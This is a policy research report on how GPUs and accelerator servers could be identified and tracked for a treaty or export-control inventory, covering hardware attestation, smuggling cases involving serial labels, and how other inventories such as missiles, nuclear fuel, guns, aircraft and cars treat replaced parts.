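Other parts of a server can sign reports too. To do so, a part needs a root of trust, the component that holds its key and that the other security checks depend on. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the root of trust can be inside the device or outside it. An external root of trust is a separate security chip that signs reports about a neighboring component.

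One board or tray can therefore have several certified identities. Nvidia's sample output for a single tray lists five items that an administrator can attest: the management controller, a processor, a programmable chip and two NVSwitches, which connect GPUs to each other. Nvidia's BlueField network card has two identities, one for its main processor and one for its management controller.

This is useful when a technician replaces the baseboard of an eight-GPU server. The H100 baseboard carries four NVSwitches, and Nvidia's *nvSwitch Claims* lists a ueid for the switch in each result. If the technician moves the eight old GPU modules to a new baseboard, the server should have four new switch identities and eight unchanged GPU identities.

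A GPU's result can also list the switches it is linked to, and a switch's result can list its GPUs. These fields are optional, but if both are present, the inspector could use them after the baseboard replacement to confirm that all eight old GPUs were connected to the four new switches. Nvidia calls the values in these fields PDIs but expands the abbreviation as "physical data interface," so a registry shouldn't assume that they match the Per Device Identifier from NVML.

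In a GB200 rack, replacing a superchip board would leave the switch identities as they were, because the switches are in separate trays.

An external root of trust has a weakness similar to a board-stored serial number's: its identity belongs to the security chip, not to the component the chip certifies. Replacing only the security chip would change the certified identity of a component that hadn't moved, and replacing only the component might leave that identity unchanged.

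The H100 may have an external root of trust. A reply in the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* describes a chain of trust that begins with an external chip, "if present," and continues through three processors on the H100. An inspector should therefore check that the identity in the inventory comes from the GPU. If a module has both a GPU identity and a board identity, recording both would help reveal a transplanted package, because a familiar GPU identity would appear with an unfamiliar board identity.

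### What the standards mean by a permanent identity

Two standards that define terms for device identity distinguish an identifier that lasts as long as the device from one that others can replace. One is the IETF's *RFC 9711*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, which Nvidia follows when formatting its attestation results. It defines the universal entity ID, or UEID, which must never change "for a given entity." The entity can be a whole device or one part of it.

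That rule works well for a GPU package, which operators don't take apart, but it is less helpful for a server. If a manufacturer gave a UEID to a server with eight GPUs, the rule wouldn't specify how many parts a technician could replace before the server became a different entity.

The IETF also defines semipermanent IDs, which may change at certain events in a device's life, such as a change of owner, a factory reset or enrollment in a management system. Repair isn't among the standard's examples, but users can choose the events. A treaty body could therefore define an ID that changes at each repair, alongside a UEID that stays the same.

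The other standard is 802.1AR, which the engineers' association IEEE (2018) wrote for equipment on local networks. A supplier installs an initial device identity, or IDevID, before delivery. The customer can then add local device identities, or LDevIDs, for use on its own network. For its ConnectX-8 network adapter, Nvidia similarly puts a certificate in write-protected memory during manufacturing and leaves other slots for the customer's certificates. As with Caliptra's owner-level keys, a registry should ignore the customer's additions and use the factory identity.

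An IDevID can last as long as the security module that holds it works. IEEE also allows for an "aggregate device" that contains several devices, each with its own identity. Which identity to use for the whole can depend on the context, and the standard assumes that somebody has already chosen one. That choice is the difficult part for an inventory of servers or superchip boards.

Even a device's initial identity may change at resale. IEEE expects that a supplier who didn't make a device may want to remove the manufacturer's IDevID and install its own. If a refurbisher did this, an old device would return to the market with a new "initial" identity. That seems unlikely for Nvidia's external roots of trust, since Nvidia (2026) doesn't support other parties' certificates on them.

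IEEE also notes that deleting an initial identity can be equivalent to decommissioning the device. This makes sense for a network device that can't connect without proving its identity. But an accelerator could still do calculations without one, so a registry shouldn't accept a deleted key as evidence that a chip is out of use.

One of IEEE's examples is close to the check an export regulator would want. When a new device first connects to a customer's network, the customer compares the serial number in its certificate with the supplier's shipping information. A match confirms that the supplier sent the device to that customer and that nobody diverted it on the way. A regulator with access to Nvidia's sales records could do the same for a replacement GPU.

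For IEEE, "permanent" largely means that an attacker can't easily change the identity, while for the IETF it means only that the ID stays the same in normal operation. The IETF standard covers devices with very weak defenses as well as strong ones, so a UEID is only as trustworthy as the hardware that holds the signing key. If an attacker steals that key, another device can impersonate the original. IEEE suggests recording the public keys of devices already admitted, so that a clone can't join later. In a treaty inventory, the same public key in two places would mean that the operator had shown one GPU twice or that somebody had copied its key.

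### Limits of a signed report

A dead GPU can't sign an attestation report. If a vendor replaces a complex with one faulty GPU, the seven healthy GPUs can sign reports before they are removed, but the faulty one may not be able to. The best substitute is the faulty GPU's last signed report, which shows that it was working on a particular date. Regular attestation would keep that date recent.

Attestation can't show that a GPU has really failed. An operator can make a working GPU stop answering by unplugging it, so a diverted GPU and a dead one look the same to the verifier. Attestation also can't find a GPU that the operator never declared. The Open Compute Project's design for checking the components of a server begins by determining which devices are present. In a data center, an inspector would need a physical count to determine that.

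A valid signature also doesn't show where the GPU is. Suppose an operator moves a declared H100 to another country and puts a broken one in its slot. When the inspector sends a fresh nonce, the operator's software could forward it to the declared GPU and return a genuine signature. IEEE tries to prevent this kind of relay by letting only trusted components request signatures, but a treaty inspector can't assume the operator's software is trustworthy. Disconnecting the server from outside networks during the check would make a relay much harder.

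The links to nearby switches provide some evidence of the GPU's surroundings. Kostal and colleagues also include a field for whether the parts in a combined result are provably bound to each other, which can be "unknown". Their result applies only to the moment the verifier collected the evidence. If somebody adds a GPU later, the whole system needs a new attestation.

Many older accelerators may be unable to prove their identity this way. Nvidia introduced the on-die root of trust and measured startup with the Hopper generation, so an inventory can't depend on them for A100s or V100s. However, Nvidia's list of result fields includes Ampere, the A100's generation, as an accepted architecture, which suggests that some support exists. Intel lists only Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as supported, and one version of its software returns an error if a server contains any unsupported GPU.

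A suitable GPU may also be in the wrong mode. The same Intel software requires the operator to turn on confidential computing, which takes effect only after a GPU reset. Kostal and colleagues mention that a GPU could instead respond "out of band," through a management channel rather than the main operating system, which would be more convenient for inspectors.

Researchers have published attacks on attestation systems. Gu and colleagues point out that the H100's security design doesn't cover an attacker who opens the package and probes its circuits.

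The manufacturer's role may be a greater obstacle to a treaty. Nvidia issues the certificates, decides which measurements are acceptable and runs the revocation service. According to Nvidia's privacy notice, its remote verification service also collects the user's IP address and the GPU's unique identity. A government might not want an American company to have that information. It might also fear that the US government could press Nvidia to revoke the certificates of genuine GPUs or certify false ones. IEEE lists coercion of a certificate authority among the risks of its own system.

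Running the verifier locally reduces this dependence but doesn't end it. Intel's local verifier still gets its reference measurements and revocation data from Nvidia. Nvidia allows checks on isolated networks, but warns that the revocation data there may be out of date.

An inspectorate could reduce its reliance on Nvidia further by saving the device public key of every GPU at the baseline inspection. It could later check a GPU's signature against its own list, even if Nvidia had revoked the certificate or shut down the service. The inspectorate would still need a certificate from Nvidia to establish that a replacement GPU was genuine, because the new GPU's key wouldn't be on the list.

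## What have recent smuggling cases shown about serial numbers?

A serial number can link a smuggled server to its original sale, but it can also make a server seem to be somewhere it isn't. In November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte matched a serial number from Chinese loan documents to a rack it had shipped to Malaysia. In March of that year, US prosecutors alleged that a smuggling ring had moved serial labels onto non-working replica servers meant for inspectors to see. The published accounts of both cases are about labels, documents and databases, and none mentions anyone reading an identifier, signed or unsigned, from a running GPU.

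### A rack pledged as collateral

On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed servers with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in a Shanghai data center. Exporters have always needed a US license to ship these GPUs to China. One of the companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered its hardware as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank. The bank's filings to Chinese regulators included a serial number for a GB300 NVL72, a 72-GPU rack, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report.

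Three Bloomberg reporters, Andy Lin, Mackenzie Hawkins and Kari Soo Lindberg, ran the serial number through a public warranty database, which showed that Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte wouldn't tell them who had first bought it, citing company policy (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

Gigabyte gave a partial answer two days later, on November 29, when it announced that the serial number belonged to a sample machine it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (黃, 2026, *自家AI伺服器遭爆流入中國、盤中挫逾半根停板！ 技嘉急澄清：合法出口馬來西亞*). DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026) adds that Gigabyte had US permission for the export.

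At a press conference on November 30, the company still didn't name the customer and said it didn't know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. It also declined to say whether it had sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose founder Bloomberg linked to the data center. The US had blacklisted Megaspeed the week before over the risk of diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says its founder left in August 2025.

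### What the match established

| Claim | Public evidence | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| The number belongs to a real Gigabyte rack | Warranty database and Gigabyte's records | Firm |
| Gigabyte shipped the rack to Malaysia in late 2025 | Gigabyte's statement | Probably true, but rests on the company's word |
| The rack is in Shanghai | Loan filings | Likely, not confirmed |
| The rack still holds its original 72 GPUs | None | Unknown |
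| A particular person or company moved it to China | None | Unknown |

A made-up serial number would have been very unlikely to match a real GB300 rack, so whoever supplied the number had probably seen the rack, its label or its paperwork. But the match alone doesn't rule out that a dishonest borrower copied the number from a shipping document and pledged a rack it didn't have.

News reports differ on how sure Gigabyte was. *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to Malaysian customer* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post) reports that the company had traced the serial numbers to its own shipments. *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (AFP, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that it was still investigating whether the rack in China was the one it had shipped. Both can be right, because Gigabyte had matched the serial numbers but not located the rack.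 黃 reports that on November 30 the company couldn't yet confirm that the rack was in Shanghai. It was checking its records against customs documents and had asked the customer for proof.

The evidence for the Malaysian sale is Gigabyte's own account, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that it exported the rack legally. Gigabyte said neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it.

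The match is weakest as evidence about the GPUs. DIGITIMES and The Business Times both describe the number as the rack's. Reuters wrote that Bloomberg had identified the chips "from their serial numbers," but this is probably loose wording for the same rack number. A rack's number doesn't change when a technician replaces a compute tray or a superchip board, so it can't show which GPUs are inside. Ordinary repairs would have changed few of the GPUs in the first year, since a rack of 72 would average less than one failed GPU a year at the replacement rates from the Delta supercomputer. But a deliberate swap could have replaced all 72 without changing the number in the loan filing.

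If Gigabyte's account is accurate, the Shanghai rack's serial number links it to a shipment in late 2025, well after the US tightened its rules in November 2023. An earlier investigation could not establish the timing. In April 2024, Reuters found that Chinese organizations had obtained restricted Nvidia chips in servers from Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro through local resellers, but it couldn't determine whether the resellers had bought the servers before the rules changed.

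Investigators won't always be able to trace equipment this way. Shuoyao's rack was discovered because a lender put the rack's serial number in a regulatory filing, and there would be no such filing for a company that paid cash. The second company in Bloomberg's report, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server and listed 32 servers with H200s, an earlier restricted GPU, when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. The published reports don't trace any of those servers to an original sale. Reuters separately found up to $270 million of AI computing equipment in Chinese central bank records of financing by companies linked to Megaspeed's founder, much of it at the same data center.

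Even the successful trace came about a year after the shipment. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) points out that Gigabyte's safeguards rely largely on paperwork, such as written promises from customers, and that serial numbers often help only after the fact. The serial number established the rack's origin, but the evidence of its destination came from the loan filing.

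### Labels on servers that didn't work

The US criminal case is a good reason not to accept a photograph of a rack with the right label if Gigabyte's customer sends one in response to the request for proof.

On March 19, 2026, the US Justice Department announced charges against Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its Taiwan general manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* summarizes the department's release and the indictment, filed in federal court in New York as case 1:26-cr-00100. Prosecutors allege that the three helped sell about $2.5 billion of servers, from 2024 onward, to a Southeast Asian company identified in the indictment only as "Company-1." They say the company posed as the final customer while the real buyers were in China, and that more than $510 million of these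 servers went to China in about three weeks in April and May 2025.

According to the indictment, the defendants and their associates kept non-working replicas in Company-1's warehouses so that the manufacturer's compliance staff would think the real servers were still there. US Commerce Department officials were due in December 2025 for a post-shipment verification, a check that exported goods are where the exporter declared them to be. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker moved labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas before the visit. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, reports that there were allegedly thousands of replicas.

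The indictment contains allegations that prosecutors still have to prove. When the Justice Department announced the charges, federal agents had arrested Liaw and Sun, and Chang was a fugitive. The most serious charge carries a sentence of up to 20 years. Supermicro isn't a defendant, and says the alleged conduct broke its rules and that the company was deceived. By April 7, its independent directors had opened their own investigation, which also covers the company's export compliance program.

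If the allegations are true, checking the serial numbers on labels would have been no better than counting the units. An inspector who compared the labels in the warehouse with the sales records could have found every serial number exactly once while the working GPUs were in China.

Storing the servers in a warehouse also made the deception easier. Boxed servers have no power, so their GPUs can't report a UUID or sign anything, and an inspector who doesn't unpack and start one can check only the label. In a working data center, a server that doesn't run stands out. An operator might say that a few were waiting for repair, but thousands would be hard to explain at any failure rate that operators have published.

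Other paperwork might not have helped. Prosecutors allege that the scheme also involved false leases, meant to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying. Gerut reports that, according to the Justice Department, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and an associate preparing the replicas. If so, the cameras recorded a substitution that the labels were meant to hide, which supports Scher and Thiergart's proposal to monitor declared chips with cameras as well as list them, although cameras help only if someone trustworthy reviews the footage.

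### What ties a number to the silicon?

The two cases differ in what the person supplying the serial number stood to gain. A bank that accepts a rack as collateral has a reason to record the right number, because it will need to find and seize the rack if the borrower doesn't pay. A smuggler facing an inspection wants the number to match the inventory, whether or not the server is real. An inspector should therefore give more weight to a serial number from a loan, insurance or warranty record than to one that an operator presents to pass a check.

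But a record made in good faith is not necessarily a reading from the hardware. The bank's staff could have copied the serial number from an invoice without seeing the rack, and the published accounts don't explain how they got it. A label or document identifies a server only if something links it to the working chips inside. A serial number read through software provides a partial link, and a signature from the GPU's own key provides a much stronger one.

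Moving labels could also defeat a trace like Bloomberg's. If the real label stays on a replica, anyone who later finds the diverted server has no label to look up. The server would still have the numbers stored on its boards and in its dies, so an investigator who could start it might recover its history. In Shanghai, the investigator would need the cooperation of the company running the rack.

Repairs are likely to further weaken the tie between a smuggled rack's label and its GPUs. An Nvidia spokesperson told Gerut that the company provides no service or support for unlawfully diverted systems. The owner of a smuggled rack can't return a failed superchip board through Nvidia's normal RMA process, and will probably turn to independent repair shops or take parts from other smuggled machines. A shop that can't get new boards has a strong reason to solder a good GPU package onto a salvaged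 board. After a few years, a label that was accurate when the rack left Malaysia might match few of the GPUs in the rack, and no vendor would have a record of the changes.

### When an honest label fades

A label can also become unreadable without any deception. In September 2026, customers on Reddit reported that Nvidia had refused to honor the warranty on their Founders Edition cards, a version of the GeForce RTX 5090, because the bracket no longer showed a legible serial number, according to Liu (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly denies RTX 5090 warranty over faded serial number*. These are consumer cards, not data-center accelerators, and the customers' own reports don't show how common the problem is.

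An unreadable sticker is a bigger problem on consumer cards, because GeForce boards apparently don't also report their serial number through software. If the sticker on a working H100 wears off, an inspector can normally use software to read the number. An unreadable sticker on a working GPU is therefore a reason to check the number another way, but is only weak evidence of tampering on its own.

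A failed GPU with a faded label is a harder case, because software may be unable to read the serial number either. If a vendor were as strict about data-center returns, the operator might be unable to send the GPU back. It would then stay in a storeroom, and the operator would have no readable serial number or vendor's receipt to show an inspector.

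## How do other inventories treat an item whose parts have been replaced?

Governments keep inventories of missiles, nuclear fuel, guns, aircraft and cars, and for each they have had to decide when a repaired item is still the same item. Often they treat it as the same if it keeps one important part, such as a missile's first stage, a gun's frame or a car's chassis. This rule is rarely enough on its own, so officials also regulate what may happen to old parts and old identification numbers. They tend to be strictest about old parts when the inventory is meant to stop things from going missing.

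### Missiles: the first stage or the canister

The 1991 START treaty limited the long-range nuclear missiles of the United States and the Soviet Union. New START, which took effect in 2011 and expired in February 2026, set lower limits for the United States and Russia. Under both treaties, what counted as a missile depended on how its owner stored it. If the owner stored and moved it in separate stages, the first stage counted as the whole missile. If the owner kept it assembled in a launch canister, the tube that protects the missile until launch, the missile and canister together counted as one missile.

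When a missile is stored in stages, its first stage counts as the missile. Technicians could replace a cracked second stage without changing the count. If they replaced the first stage, the new one would count as a missile, and so would the old one until its owner eliminated it. Counting the first stage is sensible because it is usually the largest part, and the missile can't leave the ground without it.

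The choice worked less well when two models had similar first stages. The United States stored its old Minuteman I missiles as separate stages, and the first stage had the same dimensions as those of the Minuteman II and III. Inspectors couldn't tell them apart by measuring, so the United States declared the number and location of its Minuteman I missiles every six months.

START required a unique identifier only for missiles on mobile launchers, which are harder to count by satellite than missiles in fixed silos. New START extended the requirement to all the missiles it covered and to heavy bombers. The identifier was a production number that the owner applied using its own technology.

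Under START, inspectors read a mobile missile's identifier from its canister, according to the US State Department's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol*. Some missiles also had an identifier on the first stage, which inspectors read if they could see it without opening the canister, or if the missile came out of the canister during elimination. For most of a missile's life, the number on the canister identified the missile inside, much as a rack's serial number stands for its GPUs. New START treated a canister as full from when it left the factory until someone launched the missile or removed it for elimination, so an owner couldn't lower its count by secretly emptying canisters.

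The identifiers were useful because both sides kept a shared record up to date. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes a database that listed the numbers, types and locations of the limited items. The parties notified each other about these items, and inspectors checked the information on site. One of the notification forms published by the US Department of Defense, for the arrival of a new type of prototype missile, has fields for the missile's type, unique identifier, location, date of change and remarks. Under START, a single event required only one notification, even if it changed many categories in the database. A missile sent away for repair could therefore reappear at another site under the same identifier, and the other side would know why its old position was empty.

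### Nuclear fuel: the material inside the assembly

A nuclear fuel assembly is a bundle of long metal rods filled with uranium pellets. An assembly for a common type of power reactor has more than 200 rods and its own serial number. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, focuses less on the bundle than on the uranium and plutonium inside it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that states declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and that inspectors check these declarations with measurements, surveillance and reviews of each facility's layout.

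The unit of account in the IAEA's model safeguards agreement is the "batch", a portion of nuclear material that an operator handles as a unit. At a reactor, an inspector can usually treat an intact fuel assembly as one item and verify it mostly by checking its serial number and confirming that nobody has opened it.

A rod exchange breaks that assumption. If an operator replaces a leaking rod with a solid steel one, the assembly's frame is the same and would normally keep its serial number, but the assembly now contains less nuclear material than its entry states. The operator has to correct the entry and account separately for the leaking rod, which still contains uranium and plutonium. The model agreement doesn't set a number of replaced rods after which an assembly counts as new, and no such threshold is needed because the accounts should balance either way.

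The IAEA tracks nuclear material because, as Baker notes, acquiring it is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon. Uranium and plutonium are also relatively rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. But counting fuel assemblies by serial number would miss a stolen rod if the thief had replaced it with a dummy, so an inspector would need to measure the assembly's contents to detect the theft.

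### Firearms: one part that counts as the gun

US law treats one part of a gun, the frame (on a handgun) or the receiver (on a rifle or shotgun), as a firearm in its own right. This part houses key parts of the firing mechanism. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives regulation *Identification of firearms and armor piercing ammunition* requires manufacturers to mark it with a serial number that is at least 0.003 inches deep and isn't easy to remove. A manufacturer may not use the same number on another gun.

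US law identifies a firearm by its frame. Congress had earlier tried to regulate every part, but a 1968 House report, quoted by ATF, found it "impractical to have controls over each small part of a firearm." An owner can now replace the barrel, stock and trigger without changing the gun's legal identity, but replacing the frame makes it a different firearm, even if every other part is original.

ATF (1976) set out how a gunsmith records a repair that replaces the frame of a customer's gun. The gunsmith records the damaged frame as a firearm received and the replacement as a firearm transferred, so both remain traceable. If the gunsmith then destroys the damaged frame, by cutting, severing or mangling it so that nobody can make it work again, the records must show that too. The customer does not have to fill in the usual purchase form, provided the replacement is of the same kind and goes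 back to the person who brought in the damaged gun.

Some frames consist of several pieces, only one of which normally carries the serial number. A replacement for that piece may carry the old number, but only under three conditions:

- The gun isn't in a specially controlled class, such as machine guns.
- The licensed manufacturer of the original piece marks the replacement with the same number and company details.
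- The original piece is first destroyed under that manufacturer's control or direct supervision.

The old piece must be gone before the new one goes in, so two working pieces should never have the same number. Only the original manufacturer can issue the duplicate, so the owner can't arrange the reuse alone.

A rule based on one part needs a definition that fits the product, and the old definition of a firearm's frame or receiver did not fit some later designs. It described a single part that housed the hammer, the bolt or breechblock, and the firing mechanism. The AR-15 rifle divides these between an upper and a lower receiver, so neither half fits the definition exactly. Some courts applied the wording literally. ATF's *Definition of "Frame or Receiver" and Identification of Firearms* (2022) warned that if other courts did the same, as many as 90% of firearms in the United States might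 have no regulated frame or receiver. The new definition names a single part that houses one specific component. For existing designs such as the AR-15, ATF kept the part it had already chosen.

The 2022 rule may not last in its current form. ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, updated in May 2026, leaves open whether the agency will propose changes to it. A federal judge in Texas has since found that the restrictions on kits for home-built guns violate the Second Amendment, according to Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*. The judge relied on a colonial tradition of home gunsmithing, which has little bearing on how a licensed manufacturer replaces a numbered part.

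### Aircraft: a plate and at least one surviving structure

A fireproof metal plate identifies a US aircraft by the builder's name, the model and the builder's serial number. The federal rule, eCFR's *Identification data*, forbids anyone to remove or install a plate without approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). People doing authorized maintenance may remove one when the work requires it, but may put it back only on the aircraft it came from.

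The FAA's *Methods, Techniques, and Practices Acceptable to the Administrator* (1979) gives examples of work for which a mechanic may remove an aircraft's identification plate, including paint removal and sandblasting. The mechanic may also replace the piece of structure to which the plate is attached. The plate then goes back in its original location before the aircraft returns to service. It therefore identifies the whole aircraft, unlike a gun's serial number, which identifies the particular piece of metal that carries it.

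Under the FAA's *Destroyed and Scrapped Aircraft* (2026), a rebuilt aircraft keeps its identity only if at least one primary structure survives and can be traced to that particular aircraft. A primary structure is one that carries the loads of flight, landing or cabin pressure. If an airplane has lost its wings and tail but has a repairable fuselage, mechanics can rebuild it around the fuselage and it remains the same airplane. If the fuselage needs replacing too, the FAA considers the result a replacement aircraft, and attaching the old plate to it is illegal.

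An airplane could lose all its original structure and still pass this test if the test were applied to one repair at a time. Mechanics could replace the wings one year, the tail the next and the fuselage the year after. At least one primary structure would survive each repair, but only the maintenance records would connect the last version to the first.

The FAA restricted the movement of identification plates because owners were switching them. Its 1979 circular describes someone taking the plate from a wrecked aircraft, putting it on a similar one of unknown origin and applying for an airworthiness certificate with the wreck's data. This saved the time and expense of showing that the aircraft matched an approved design. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors allege a similar trick with serial-number stickers, which they say went onto machines that didn't work.

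An aircraft's data plate can remain after the aircraft is destroyed. The FAA doesn't require the owner to hand it in, but destroys any plates that owners send. It worries that people sell plates and logbooks with wreckage to buyers who want to give another aircraft that identity. An older FAA procedure for replacement plates, *8130.2F Data Plate Replacement*, was stricter and required the owner to surrender the old plate if it was available. An FAA office copied the old plate, destroyed it and sent a letter for the aircraft's permanent file.

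The registry is the main safeguard for destroyed aircraft. The owner must return the registration certificate within 21 days, and the registry refuses later applications for an aircraft listed as destroyed. But the FAA found that several owners may not have returned their certificates, so some destroyed aircraft still appeared to be validly registered. The agency also acknowledges that judging whether an aircraft is beyond repair can be subjective, and an owner who disagrees with the judgment can submit a plan to rebuild the aircraft around a surviving structure.

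### British road vehicles: from points to paperwork

Until August 2025, Britain's Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) used points to decide whether a "radically altered" vehicle, such as a sedan stretched into a limousine, could keep its registration number. DVLA's *Registering historic, classic, rebuilt vehicles and vehicles converted to electric* gives the scores:

| Original component | Points |
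|---|---|
| Chassis or monocoque bodyshell (a body that also serves as the frame) | 5 |
| Front and back suspension | 2 |
| Both axles | 2 |
| Transmission | 2 |
| Steering assembly | 2 |
| Engine | 1 |

A vehicle needed at least 8 points, including the 5 for the chassis or bodyshell. A new chassis supplied by the manufacturer as a direct replacement also earned the 5 points, but one that had been drilled, cut or welded earned none.

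The points system in effect treated the chassis as a designated part and required some supporting evidence from the other components. A vehicle with its chassis and any two other components scored at least 8, while one with its chassis and a single other component scored at most 7. The result was the same as under DVLA's separate rule for rebuilt vehicles, which required the chassis or bodyshell plus any two other major components. The five other components add up to 9 points, so a vehicle could have passed on those alone without the special requirement for the chassis.

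A vehicle has a registration number on its license plate and a vehicle identification number (VIN) that is normally stamped into the chassis or bodyshell. A vehicle that failed the test got a new VIN, an inspection and a registration number beginning with "Q," which warns buyers that its age or identity is uncertain or that somebody has altered it.

Under the old rules, a car could lose its identity over work as minor as drilling the original chassis to fit an electric motor, yet it could keep its registration number if a mechanic replaced the entire chassis with a new one from the manufacturer. A public consultation in 2024 drew 1,371 responses. According to DVLA's *Response summary report* (2025), 48.6% of those who chose an answer wanted to keep the main emphasis on the chassis or bodyshell, 32.8% did not and the rest were unsure.

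DVLA (2025) announced policies for vehicles of any age that took effect on August 26, 2025. DVLA's *Making changes to a vehicle* (2026) contains the current guidance. The table shows how the policies affect a car with a rusty chassis and a car converted to electric power, assuming that enough other original parts remain and nobody doubts the car's identity.

| Work on the car | Before August 26, 2025 | Since then |
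|---|---|---|
| Weld a new section into the original chassis | New VIN and Q number | Keeps both numbers; no need to notify DVLA |
| Fit a new chassis of the same specification | Keeps registration number but gets a new VIN | Keeps both numbers; owner must notify DVLA |
| Fit a second-hand chassis of the same specification | New VIN and Q number | Keeps both numbers; owner must notify DVLA and identify the donor vehicle |
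| Drill the chassis for an electric conversion | New VIN and Q number | Keeps both numbers; owner must notify DVLA |

An owner who replaces a car's chassis now has to document the car's continuity. The owner sends DVLA photographs of the whole car, the VIN stamped on the old chassis and the engine number, along with a statement of the parts used and either a receipt for the replacement chassis or the donor vehicle's registration certificate. DVLA then authorizes a garage to stamp the car's VIN onto the replacement. If the replacement already has a number, the garage partly obliterates it by stamping a row of dashes over it. The car gets a new registration certificate with a note such as "Rebuilt."

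A Q number is now mainly for vehicles whose identity is in doubt. Grounds for doubt include signs of tampering with the VIN, two vehicles with the same claimed identity, or an owner who doesn't present the vehicle for a requested inspection. The owner has to supply enough evidence to keep the original numbers.

Unlike the American rule for guns, DVLA's guidance on the new procedure has no step for destroying the old part, in this case a chassis that still carries the VIN. If somebody built another car on that chassis, two vehicles could show the same number, and DVLA would have to use the photographs and receipts to decide which one should keep it.

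DVLA had practical reasons to loosen its rules. Owners of historic vehicles care about provenance, and a vehicle more than 40 years old may qualify for a tax exemption. DVLA also pointed out that modern vehicles store the VIN in their electronic control units. A car given a new VIN after a chassis replacement could therefore show one number on its chassis and another in its electronics.

### What each approach gives up

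| Inventory | What carries the identity | Repair that preserves it | Repair that ends it | What happens to the old part or number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles stored in stages | First stage | New upper stage | New first stage | The old first stage counts until its owner eliminates it |
| Nuclear fuel | Serial number, backed by accounts of the material | Exchange of rods | No fixed limit | Removed rods stay in the accounts |
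| US firearms | Frame or receiver | New barrel or stock | New frame | The gunsmith records the old frame; the number is reusable only after destruction |
| US aircraft | Plate and at least one primary structure | New wings and tail on the old fuselage | Replacement of every primary structure | The owner may keep the plate but not use it on another aircraft |
| British vehicles before August 2025 | Chassis and two other major components | New engine and steering | Altered or second-hand chassis | The vehicle gets a new VIN and a Q number |
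| British vehicles since then | VIN and DVLA's records | Even a new chassis | None, unless the identity is in doubt | No requirement to destroy the old chassis |

Designating one part gives quick, predictable answers. A gunsmith doesn't have to judge how much of a gun is original, and an inspector needs to find only one number. But the inventory doesn't track the other parts, so someone could replace all of them without changing the gun's record. The choice of part can also stop fitting when designs change, as it did with split receivers. And if the part is only a container, as with a missile canister, its number is useful only while something prevents people from changing the contents.

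Weighing several parts comes closer to what people usually mean by "the same car." It also makes forgery harder, because a forger needs more than one genuine part. But someone has to examine all those parts and know which were original, and the threshold can produce odd results, such as when a car lost its identity because of a drilled hole. The FAA considers each wreck individually instead of scoring it, which is fairer to unusual cases but slower and easier to dispute.

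A continuous record can preserve an item's identity through any repair, including one that replaces the designated part. This is how a British car can now keep its identity when its chassis is replaced. But a break in the record may be impossible to mend. If an owner throws away a rusted chassis without photographing the VIN, no later inspection of the car can replace that evidence. A record also covers only what its keepers know about. Baker recounts that the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

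Each of these inventories combines approaches. Gunsmiths keep records of frames, New START combined its counting rules with notifications, and the DVLA still requires the original chassis and two other components for some cars converted with a kit of parts.

The bigger difference is in what officials fear. The FAA and DVLA worry mostly about an unacceptable item passing as an approved one, such as an unsafe airplane carrying an approved airplane's identification plate, so they concentrate on the repaired item and are fairly relaxed about the parts removed from it. Under a missile treaty or nuclear safeguards, the greater danger is a working item that has lost its identity and is missing from the records, so the rules require tracking a removed missile stage or fuel rod until its owner eliminates it or accounts for it elsewhere. The same concern applies to an accelerator inventory kept for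 a treaty or an export rule, because a GPU removed from a server might end up at an undeclared site.

### Where accelerators differ

There are too many accelerators for some of these methods to work. New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, few enough for officials to track each one. A single large AI operator may have 100,000 GPUs and replace one or two a day. An agency that reviewed each repair as the FAA reviews a wrecked airplane would soon have a backlog.

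Rebuilding an airplane or a classic car can take months, which gives an official time to approve the plan or authorize a new stamp. But a technician can replace a GPU module in an afternoon, and the operator loses money while the server is down. Operators would resist any rule that made them wait for permission before each repair, so routine replacements would probably have to be recorded afterward.

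An accelerator registry can be much stricter than DVLA about when an old identity ends. The owner of a 1960s sports car wants it to remain that car because its history is part of its value, and DVLA had to take that into account. A data-center operator wants a certain amount of computing and doesn't care which GPU provides it, so if a registry treated a replacement GPU as a new item, the operator would lose only the time needed to fill in the record.

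But identifying an accelerator doesn't establish its capacity, which is what it is valued for. A GPU with a faulty memory channel permanently disabled is still the same GPU but has slightly less memory bandwidth, and a newer model in the same slot may do several times as much work as the old one. Nuclear accounts record how much material each item contains as well as which item it is. An accelerator's capacity is harder to verify than the amount of nuclear material, because a GPU emits no radiation for an inspector to measure.

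## What should count as the same chip?

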